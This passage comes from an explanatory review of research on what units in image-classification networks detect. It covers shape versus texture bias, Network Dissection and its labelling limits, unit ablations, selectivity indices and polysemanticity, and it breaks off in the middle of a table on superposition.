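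Real units probably respond to jumbled heads more than the formula implies, because some parts of the head also excite the later units through more direct connections. The researchers had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

### Experiments on shape and texture

A network can contain such circuits and still classify most photographs by other means. Several experiments from 2018 and 2019 suggested that an object's overall shape had little influence on how networks classified it.

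Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, a method that redraws one image with the textures of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same images. The researchers then calculated

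shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) is the number of answers that matched the shape and N(texture) the number that matched the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, InceptionV1 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The score ignores answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 31 shape answers and 69 texture answers on 1,000 images scores the same as one that gives 310 and 690. This matters because a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

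The preference for texture also depends on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. On ordinary photographs, the correct category was among the five highest-scoring ones 82.6% of the time for the network trained on repainted images and 92.9% of the time for the normally trained one. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use shape more, but training on ordinary photographs does little to make them do so.

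Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how far a network can get without any overall shape. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A BagNet scores every patch for every category and then averages:

score(category) = (1/N) · Σ evidence(category, patch i)

The formula doesn't include the positions of the patches, so five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one. Even so, top-five accuracy was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image. With 17-pixel patches, accuracy was about the same as AlexNet's.

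This shows that classifying ImageNet images doesn't require overall shape, but an ordinary network might use it anyway. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested several ordinary networks by masking separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the combined effect should equal the sum of the separate effects. This was roughly true in VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16's accuracy also fell surprisingly little, from 90.1% to 79.4%, on images scrambled into textures. However, the scrambling preserves statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may make the test easier for a network than for a person.

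Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the effects of local contours and overall shape separately. They altered six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, making two versions of each. One version rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still ranked the correct category in its top five for five of the six, while people who saw them for one second recognised 23%. The other version kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. VGG-19 got none of these right, while people recognised 92%.

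The contrast is striking, but it comes from only six images. Rearranging the parts also affected VGG-19 somewhat, since it gave the correct category 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact. The sawtooth edge adds misleading evidence as well as removing useful curves. The network often classified these images as curly-haired dogs, presumably because the jagged edge resembled fur.

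Their other experiments give mixed evidence on whether VGG-19 classifies by texture. When Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, the network's top five included the shape's category for eight images and the texture's category for seven. It gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of 20 artefacts but only 3 of 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, says the experiment showed that the networks classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. VGG-19's top five included the correct category for 20 of 40 black silhouettes but only two of 40 outline drawings. That figure was only seven when the silhouettes were white on black, so even the network's use of contours depended on colour.

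### Texture or local shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the result from the conflicting images. They have three objections to the method:

- The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network receives more evidence for the texture's category.
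- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

The first objection is the strongest. Geirhos and colleagues counted an image of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, so some of their textures contained complete objects. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives more examples where recognisable structure from the texture image remains in the final picture.

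Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid of tiles and shuffled them, smoothed away fine texture, or removed colour. This table shows the accuracy on altered images as a share of the accuracy on the originals:

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
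|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The researchers treat the coarse shuffle as a test of global shape and the fine shuffle as a test of local shape. They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

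The fine shuffle would also harm a network that uses local texture, however. Its tiles are about 37 pixels wide. For a patch of width q and tiles of width t, the share of patch positions that fit inside a single tile is roughly

((t − q + 1) / t)²

For BagNet's 33-pixel patches, this is about 33% with the coarse tiles but only 2% with the fine ones. We would therefore expect a large drop between the two shuffles for any network that relies on patterns a few dozen pixels wide, whether shapes or textures.

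The smoothing test is better evidence against the texture explanation, but it is incomplete because, by the researchers' own measure, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place. The coarse shuffle provides little evidence about overall shape, since people lost almost no accuracy either and a 75-pixel tile can contain most of a dog's face.

Part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include repeated small shapes. Burgert and colleagues define it mainly as fine surface detail and count the shapes of parts as local shape. A row of bottle necks could therefore be texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Both groups found that a normally trained ResNet-50 relies on local features much more than people do.

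*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping the local content the same. The two images in each pair are made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

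Some of the 86 models were almost insensitive to arrangement, and others performed nearly as well as humans. BagNets scored near chance. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one trained to match images with text scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were within two percentage points. The best models were all transformers, trained either without labels or with text.

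Training on repainted images greatly raises shape bias but barely improved the anagram score. Doshi and colleagues point out that shape bias can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, without becoming better at using shape. The same caution applies to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which also measures shape bias with conflicting images.

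Some newer models are clearly sensitive to how parts are arranged, so it is wrong to say that image networks only recognise textures. There is still good evidence that older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on local patterns. InceptionV1 is probably one of these networks, though only the experiment with conflicting images tested it directly.

### How a unit can detect dogs without their outline

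A unit can respond reliably to dogs by adding up local evidence. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a dog, so the odds of a dog are 1 to 9. If certain local features occur independently of one another, the odds after finding them are

odds(dog | features) = odds(dog) × Π [P(feature | dog) / P(feature | no dog)]

Suppose a patch of fur is 5 times as common in photographs of dogs as in other photographs, a floppy ear 8 times and a wet nose 10 times. Together, they raise the odds that a photograph shows a dog from 1:9 to 400:9, or a probability of about 98%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a unit can calculate with one weight per feature and a bias. The calculation doesn't use the features' positions or the dog's outline.

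The evidence doesn't even have to come from the object. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. A unit that relied on these cues would seem to detect a kind of fish if we judged it by the photographs it responds to, and its semantic level would look high even though it was responding to a hand.

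Olah and colleagues remark that people often lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. A unit might respond to fur, to the outline of a whole dog, or to something in between, such as a collection of dog features in any arrangement or facial features in the right arrangement. The weights of the dog-head circuit suggest that it detects facial features in the right arrangement. This is more than texture, but the network could still ignore the shape of the body. Distinguishing these four kinds of unit requires images with rearranged or missing parts.

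### Tracing concepts through every layer

The car and dog-head circuits are hand-picked examples. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, developed an automatic way to trace how a network builds up evidence for a category. They look for concepts in the activity of whole layers instead of in single units, and the method has three steps:

1. It takes 50 photographs of one category and divides them into regions with similar activity. It starts at the deepest layer and splits each region further at every earlier layer.
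2. It runs each region through the network on its own and groups regions that produce similar activity. Each group counts as a concept.
3. For each pair of concepts in different layers, it nudges the earlier layer's activity towards the earlier concept and calculates whether the later layer's activity moves closer to the later concept.

The strength of a connection is the share of the later concept's regions for which the nudge has this effect:

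strength = regions that move closer / all regions tested

In VGG-16's map for "tow truck", wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth layer contribute to a "wheel on the road" concept in the ninth. In InceptionV1's map for "jay", colours and bird parts in an early layer contribute to larger bird parts, which combine with branches and background to form whole birds. The last layer separates blue jays from other jays.

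These maps look like the standard account of parts forming objects, but this is partly because the method splits later regions to get earlier ones, so the earlier pieces are always smaller and lie inside the later ones. The connection strengths are more independent evidence, but they measure how often a nudge helps, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent effect gets the maximum score of 1. Two checks suggest that the maps capture something real. Suppressing the discovered concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, and concepts with stronger paths to the output tended to produce higher scores for the category.

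When Kowal and colleagues mapped every layer of three networks, the number of concepts per category peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. In the "tow truck" map, the background concept included roads, trees and the car being towed, and it strongly influenced the final score. The maps can also help explain mistakes. ResNet-50 classified one tricycle as a rickshaw because the folding hood and the background were closer to concepts in the "rickshaw" map, even though the activity for the wheels and handlebars matched the "tricycle" map.

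## Which kinds of concept units match at each layer

The maps by Kowal and colleagues follow chosen categories through a network, but they don't show how many units in each layer detect colours, textures, parts or objects. Counting them requires giving every unit the same test. The best-known test, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), compares where a unit responds with where an image contains a labelled concept.

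### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs images in which every pixel has labels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one set, called Broden, with six kinds of label:

| Kind | Number of labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

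A pixel can have several labels. For instance, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, while most other labels apply to an outlined region.

For each unit, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's response at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that the response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
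3. Enlarge the grid of responses to the size of the image, filling in intermediate values by interpolation, and mark every pixel where the result reaches T.
4. Compare the marked pixels with each label and calculate a score, the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, and count the unit as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

The score is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

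where M is the set of marked pixels in an image and L the set of pixels with the label. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind. An IoU of 1 means that the two sets are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap.

Suppose the image set has 100,000 pixels. The threshold then marks about 500 of them for each unit. The following table scores an imaginary unit against three labels:

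| Label | Pixels with the label | Overlap with the unit's 500 | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10,000 | 150 | 10,350 | 0.014 |
| Dog | 2,000 | 300 | 2,200 | 0.136 |
| Head | 400 | 250 | 650 | 0.385 |

The unit is labelled a "head" detector, although it overlaps more dog pixels than head pixels. Its score for "dog" is lower because it misses most of the dog's body.

The fixed threshold also limits the score for common concepts. A perfect grass unit, with all 500 pixels on grass, would score only 500/10,000 = 0.05. If a concept covers a share q of the pixels, and q is more than 0.5%, then

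IoU ≤ 0.005 / q

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore can't reach the 0.04 cut-off, however well a unit detects it. This limit holds for colours, which are labelled in every image, but is only approximate for objects, because the sums leave out images without object labels. The cut-off is harder to reach for some concepts than for others. Bau and colleagues found that changing it changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

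### The layers of AlexNet

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared the automatic labels with descriptions by people. The network was an AlexNet that had learned to classify photographs of places into 205 kinds of scene. Three people wrote a short phrase for each unit after looking at the image patches that excited it most, and other people judged whether the phrase was valid. The table counts the units whose descriptions passed:

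| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the described units in the first layer and 18% in the fifth. The share of parts and objects rises from 4% to 67%, with the steepest increase between the second and third layers, from 17% to 49%. This strongly supports the claim that semantic level rises with depth, at least in this network.

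The automatic labels show a later shift. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) publishes lists of the label and score of every unit in a layer. One of them, MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, covers the third layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. Another, MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, covers the fifth. Sorting the units that pass by kind gives these totals:

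| | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 57 | 35 |
| Object | 31 | 53 |
| Part | 7 | 3 |
| Scene | 3 | 8 |
| Colour | 3 | 1 |
| Material | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 101 of 384 | 102 of 256 |

Textures are the most common kind of concept in the third layer and objects in the fifth, though a third of the fifth layer's detectors still match textures. The lists come from different points in training, so small differences between them mean little, but this larger pattern is clear.

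The object units in the third and fifth layers also tend to match different kinds of objects. In the third layer, 26 of the 31 object units have one of eight labels: grass, tree, sky, road, water, sea, mountain or plant. A unit could match most of these by colour or texture alone. In the fifth layer, only 24 of the 53 object units have one of these labels. Most of the others match things with a typical shape, such as cars, beds, horses and aeroplanes. The semantic level therefore seems to rise more between these layers than the number of object units suggests.

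Neither table shows a stage in which part detectors dominate before object detectors do. People described no more than 17 units as part detectors in any layer, and the automatic lists contain even fewer. These low counts may reflect the smaller choice of part labels, but they give little support to a simple sequence from textures to parts to objects.

### The missing labels for corners and curves

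None of Broden's six kinds of label covers contours. The list for the third layer labels all 384 units, including those that fail the cut-off, but none as "edge", "corner" or "curve". The closest labels are textures such as "zigzagged", "swirly", "spiralled" and "lined".

Unit 76 has the highest score in that list, 0.22, and matches "zigzagged". A zigzag is a row of corners, so a corner unit could get this label. A unit for diagonal stripes might get it too, and the score can't distinguish the two. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, people described one unit as "round", but the algorithm labeled it "swirly". In the scene-trained network, people described a unit in the fourth layer as "horizontal lines", and the algorithm labeled it "crosswalk", which is categorized as a part in Broden.

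Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, however clear the concept is to a person. When they asked people whether the automatic labels described most of a unit's top image patches, people accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer, 54% in the third and 71% in the fifth. For labels written by people, the figures were 82%, 83% and 91%. The automatic labels were therefore least reliable in the first layer, where simple features are most common.

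The method can miss many units in the first layer. MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Only 13 of the 96 units reach the threshold: six for colours, six for textures and one for an object. Most of the others have labels such as "chequered", "striped" or "lined", with scores of 0.01 or 0.02. Many of them are probably Gabor filters, which are among the best-understood units in any network. Twelve of the 13 matches are in the second half of the layer's numbering. If the numbering follows the two branches of the original AlexNet, the half with few matches is the black-and-white one.

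The one object label in that layer is "sky". A filter 11 pixels wide can't recognise the sky, and people described the unit as "blue". The algorithm labelled it "sky" because the sky is usually blue and the unit's responses overlapped the sky more closely than they overlapped everything blue. The limit on common concepts contributes to such errors by lowering the scores of widespread colours. The colour units that pass in the three lists match red, yellow, blue or purple, and none matches black or white.

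A missing label can therefore have two effects on a curve unit. The unit may fail the cut-off, or it may pass as a detector for an object that has curves. Imagine a curve unit with 500 marked pixels, of which 100 lie on the rims of wheels. If wheels cover 1,000 pixels, the score for "wheel" is

100 / (1,000 + 500 − 100) = 0.07

The unit counts as a wheel detector even though 80% of its strongest responses are not on wheels. Olah and colleagues found errors of this kind in InceptionV1. Curve and boundary units in mixed3b received weak object labels, and a unit that detects whiskers was labeled "cat".

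These errors distort the middle of the depth profile most, because the standard account places corners and curves there. Suppose a middle layer has 100 units: 10 for colours, 30 for textures, 40 for contours and 20 for parts or objects. If all the contour units fail, parts and objects make up 20 of 60 detectors, or 33% instead of 20%. If ten of the contour units instead pass under labels like "wheel", the share rises to 30 of 70, or 43%. The profile would seem to go straight from colours and textures to parts and objects, even though contour units were the most common kind.

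Human descriptions avoid some of these errors but not all. Zhou and colleagues sorted them into the same six kinds, none of which covers contours, so even a unit that everyone called "round" had to be counted as something else. The steep rise between AlexNet's second and third layers could therefore include contour units that were put in other categories. Neither method can test whether a corner-and-curve stage comes between edges and objects. Evidence for that stage has to come from the drawn shapes and weights that researchers used to study curve detectors.

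### The last layers of VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised method to a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of marked positions from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the largest share of the image that a concept can cover and still be detected. They also replaced the hand-labelled images with images labelled by a segmentation model, a separate network that predicts what each pixel shows.

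The new set has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. It has no textures, and many of the "parts" are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. Counts from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The segmentation model also makes errors, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects, so a unit's score can be lower because a label is wrong.

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. Object labels were most numerous in the last one, conv5_3, and part labels two layers earlier, in conv5_1:

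| Different concepts matched | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

From conv5_1 to conv5_3, the number of objects matched nearly doubles while the number of parts falls slightly. Both layers have 512 units and the same resolution, so unequal layer sizes can't explain the difference. The receptive field does grow, from 132 to 196 pixels across by the recursion given earlier, which leaves more room for whole objects. This pattern is closer than the AlexNet results to the standard account, in which parts come before objects, but conv5_3 still matches almost as many parts as conv5_1.

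Unit 150 in conv5_3 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The network learned to detect them without aeroplane labels, though its training labels included scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". To test the unit on new photographs, Bau and colleagues used it alone to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from its other categories. A simple threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the accuracies on aeroplanes and on everything else.

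That is impressive for one unit, but it doesn't make the unit selective. If the unit is equally accurate on photographs with and without an aeroplane, it responds above the threshold to 14.4% of those without one. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are aeroplanes, so in a balanced sample of all the categories, only about 1% of the photographs above the threshold would show an aeroplane. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) likewise found that units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection classifies as object detectors miss many examples of the object and respond to many other things.

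Some labels are also narrower than what their units respond to. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, unit 759 of the layer inception_4e matches "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, higher than the VGG-16 unit's score. According to Bau and colleagues, it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Unit 225 in the same layer matches "dog" but also responds to horses. The first unit may detect a simple shape, and the second may detect a broader kind of animal than dogs.

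### Whether the object units matter

A unit could match trees without the network using it to classify anything. To test this, Bau and colleagues ablated chosen conv5_3 units without retraining the network and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Half of the test photographs showed that scene, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

They first removed each unit on its own to find out which ones mattered most for each scene. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed units in groups:

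| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy on all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units reduced the accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effect on separate ones, so the result isn't an artefact of choosing units that happened to matter for the test images. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

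The experiment shows that the network depends on a small group of units for each kind of scene. It is weaker evidence that these units matter because they detect objects, since the researchers chose them by importance instead of by label. A more direct test would compare object units with equally active units that match no concept. The closest evidence is a correlation in which units that were among the four most important for more scenes also tended to match their labels more closely.

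Bau and colleagues also attacked the classifier. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to see, but enough that the network classified it as a bedroom. The changes weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of units for beds, sofas and people's heads. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were the ones that mattered most for the original and false categories. This further suggests that the object units carry much of the information that the final layers use, even when the units' responses are wrong.

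### Single units or combinations of units

Network Dissection tests one unit at a time, which would make little sense if any random mixture of units matched concepts equally well. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activity of AlexNet's fifth layer. If f(x) is the list of the layer's 256 responses at one position, the rotated list is

r = Q f(x)

where Q is a random rotation matrix. Each entry of r is a weighted sum of all 256 responses.

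With two units, the idea is easy to follow. Let d be the response of a dog unit and g the response of a grass unit. A rotation by 45° gives

r₁ = (d + g) / √2

r₂ = (g − d) / √2

A dog alone and grass alone both give r₁ = 0.71, so r₁ alone isn't enough to tell them apart. But no information is lost, because (r₁ − r₂) / √2 equals d. In the same way, a network can undo any rotation before its next layer and classify every image exactly as before.

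After a full rotation, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each for scene-trained and ImageNet-trained networks, and found a drop in both. They also retrained, from scratch, the layers that follow the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated responses and 51.9% with the original ones, so later layers can learn about equally well from either.

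This shows that single units match concepts better than random directions do, and that a network can classify well without this advantage. It doesn't show that single units are the best directions to study. Suppose dogs cover 2,000 pixels and four units each mark a different 500 of them. Each unit scores only 0.25 for "dog" and may get the label "head" or "leg" instead, but together the four mark exactly the 2,000 dog pixels.

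Researchers can look for combinations of units that together represent a concept by learning a weight for each unit in a layer. For 20 common kinds of object, the combinations generally locate and classify the object better in deeper layers. On average, adding units improves a combination until it has about 40 or 50, and this number is similar across layers. So deeper layers hold better information about objects, but they don't seem to concentrate it in fewer units. A count of single-unit detectors can miss a concept that the layer as a whole represents well.

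### How much depends on training

Units in the same layer of the same architecture can match very different concepts depending on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues compared networks that had learned without human labels, through tasks such as adding colour to greyscale photographs or putting shuffled pieces of an image in order. Nearly all used AlexNet or a close variant. Their fifth layers had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and the network that learned to add colour had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input was greyscale.

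Training on scenes seems to produce more object units than training on ImageNet's object categories, perhaps because a photograph of a kitchen contains many kinds of object, each of which helps to identify the room. Object and scene detectors were more numerous in the higher layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 when these networks were trained on scenes, so the direction of the trend is not specific to one architecture.

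Object units can form without first being texture units. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, and Zhou and colleagues found no earlier period in which units matched textures or materials. Individual units did change concepts, including two that matched roads before they matched cars and aeroplanes.

Retraining a network for a new task gives a clue to what lies behind some object labels. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept the same concept. They compared the old and new concepts of the other 117:

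| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

After retraining, one unit that had matched white dogs matched waterfalls instead. Only 13 of the changed units switched to a similar type of object, while 96 switched to something with a similar shape, texture or colour. The researchers judged the similarities themselves, and the pattern may arise because low-level features are the easiest to reuse during retraining. Still, the result suggests that many units with object labels also depend on simpler properties.

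The recent paper *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* finds the same trend but a smaller change, without relying on a fixed list of labels. People rated dimensions of the models' activity at different depths, where a dimension can span many units. They judged 3% of the dimensions to be semantic in early layers and 19% in the penultimate layer. That 19% is much lower than the 67% of described units that matched parts or objects in AlexNet's fifth layer, but the two figures measure different things. Raters might not count a dimension for a wheel's round shape as semantic, while Network Dissection would credit a unit for "wheel".

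## Whether a unit responds to one thing or several

The label Network Dissection gives a unit leaves out everything else the unit responds to. The GoogLeNet "airplane" unit also responds to white ellipsoids, but it may still detect only one thing, such as a smooth white shape. Researchers therefore have to measure how much else a unit responds to and work out whether those things have anything in common.

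Researchers disagree most about what the different things a unit responds to have in common. Unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, helped convince many researchers that networks store unrelated concepts in the same units. In 2026, one of the people who made the unit famous argued that it detects a V shape.

### An index of selectivity for one category

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), a team at DeepMind, measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

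selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average response to the category that excites it most, and μrest is its average response to all other categories. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every category and 1 if it responds to only one.

The following table applies it to five imaginary units in a network with ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

| Imaginary unit | μmax | μrest | Index |
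|---|---|---|---|
| Responds equally to everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Detects curves, which are twice as common in photographs of clocks | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Detects all dogs, which make up 100 categories | 1 | 0.099 | 0.82 |
| Detects five categories of cat and five of car | 1 | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| Responds to a few butterflies and a few other things | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The curve unit and the dog unit each detect only one kind of thing, but they score lower than the unit for cats and cars because the index measures selectivity for a single output category. "Curve" isn't an output category, and ImageNet splits dogs into about a hundred.

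The butterfly unit shows a different problem. Suppose it responds with a strength of 10 to 10% of butterfly photographs and to 0.1% of all other photographs. With 100 photographs in each category, it responds to 10 butterfly photographs and about 100 others. It scores 0.98 even though it misses 90% of the butterfly photographs and about 90% of its responses are to something else.

Gale and colleagues found similar problems in real units when they compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet. The index overstated selectivity, and so did precision, the share of a unit's strongest responses that come from one category. If 95 of a unit's 100 strongest responses are to butterflies, its precision is 95%, but those 95 are only 7% of the butterflies in an image set that has 1,300. They preferred to measure how many members of a category a unit detects and how often it responds to anything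 else. By that standard, AlexNet's most selective units were poor object detectors, and so were the supposed object detectors they tested in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

Requiring a unit to classify photographs on its own is a strict standard, because a unit can supply useful evidence for a category without meeting it. But it is the right standard for calling a unit a "dog detector", and few units in the middle of a network seem to meet it.

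### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues also deleted units to find out how much networks depend on them. They found that highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Networks that generalised well to new images relied much less on single units than networks that had memorised their training data.

It is easy to read too much into this result, because a selective unit can matter a great deal for a few categories while barely affecting average accuracy. In a test with 1,000 equally common categories, removing a unit that helps with only one category can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network can't recognise that category without it. In the ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues, removing the units that mattered most for ski resorts likewise barely changed accuracy across all scenes.

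If a selectivity index can give a high score to a unit that doesn't respond to most members of its category, then a group of "highly selective" units chosen by that index may include many that aren't selective in any useful sense.

### A score for mixed units in ResNet-50

A low selectivity score doesn't distinguish a unit for all dogs from one for several unrelated things. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to detect the unrelated kind directly. For each unit, their method has four steps:

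1. Collect the 50 image patches that excite the unit most.
2. Use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to turn each patch into a list of 512 numbers. Patches with similar content get similar lists.
3. Divide the patches into two to five clusters, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation.
4. Score the clusters in three ways: how well separated they are (S), how closely they correspond to the image categories (Q), and how clearly CLIP can name each one (D).

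They compare each score with what chance would produce and convert it to a scale on which 0.5 means chance and 1 means far above it. The polysemanticity index is the product

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

so a unit at chance on all three scores gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

They applied this to the last two stages of a ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4. The median unit in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the units in layer3. In layer4, the patches for unit 1680 split almost evenly between upright, column-like structures and foliage. Unit 1721 responded consistently to dog faces and scored lower than unit 1680.

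This apparent fall in selectivity with depth is the reverse of the trend in InceptionV1's curve units, which stop responding to opposite curves by mixed3b. It may not be a real fall, because the index depends on semantic level as well as on mixing. Suppose a layer3 unit responds to fur and to lattices. Both textures appear in many categories, so the unit's clusters won't correspond closely to categories and Q will be low. A layer4 unit that responds to dog faces and car wheels is no more mixed, but its clusters correspond to categories and are easy to name, so Q will be higher. The index would therefore tend to rise with depth even if every unit in both layers responded to exactly two things.

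D can also rise for units that aren't meaningfully mixed. The method always uses at least two clusters, so it splits every unit's patches. If a dog unit's patches split into pugs and greyhounds, both clusters match categories and have clear names. The similarity between the names doesn't lower D, because D measures only how clearly CLIP can name each cluster.

The comparison with chance is also flawed. For S, Gupta and Kumar apply the same rotation to all the lists of numbers and cluster them again. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be as well separated as before, apart from small differences between runs of the clustering algorithm. Yet in their table, S perfectly separates real units in layer4 from this baseline. The table and the text also give different scores for how well the whole index separates the two, 0.987 in one and 0.599 in the other, where 0.5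 is no better than guessing.

They then pasted patches into images to test ten high-scoring layer4 units. Adding a patch from the same cluster raised a unit's response, but adding one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. The drop is odd because every patch in both clusters was among the 50 that activated the unit most strongly. The rankings were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.41 between the ranking based on 50 patches and one based on 30. The study shows that some units respond strongly to distinct groups of images, but it is weak evidence that deeper units are more mixed.

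### How several units could share several curves

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them.

Four imaginary units are enough to show how this could work for curves. Suppose a layer has to represent curves at six orientations, and each orientation activates a different pair of units at strength 1:

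| Orientation | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
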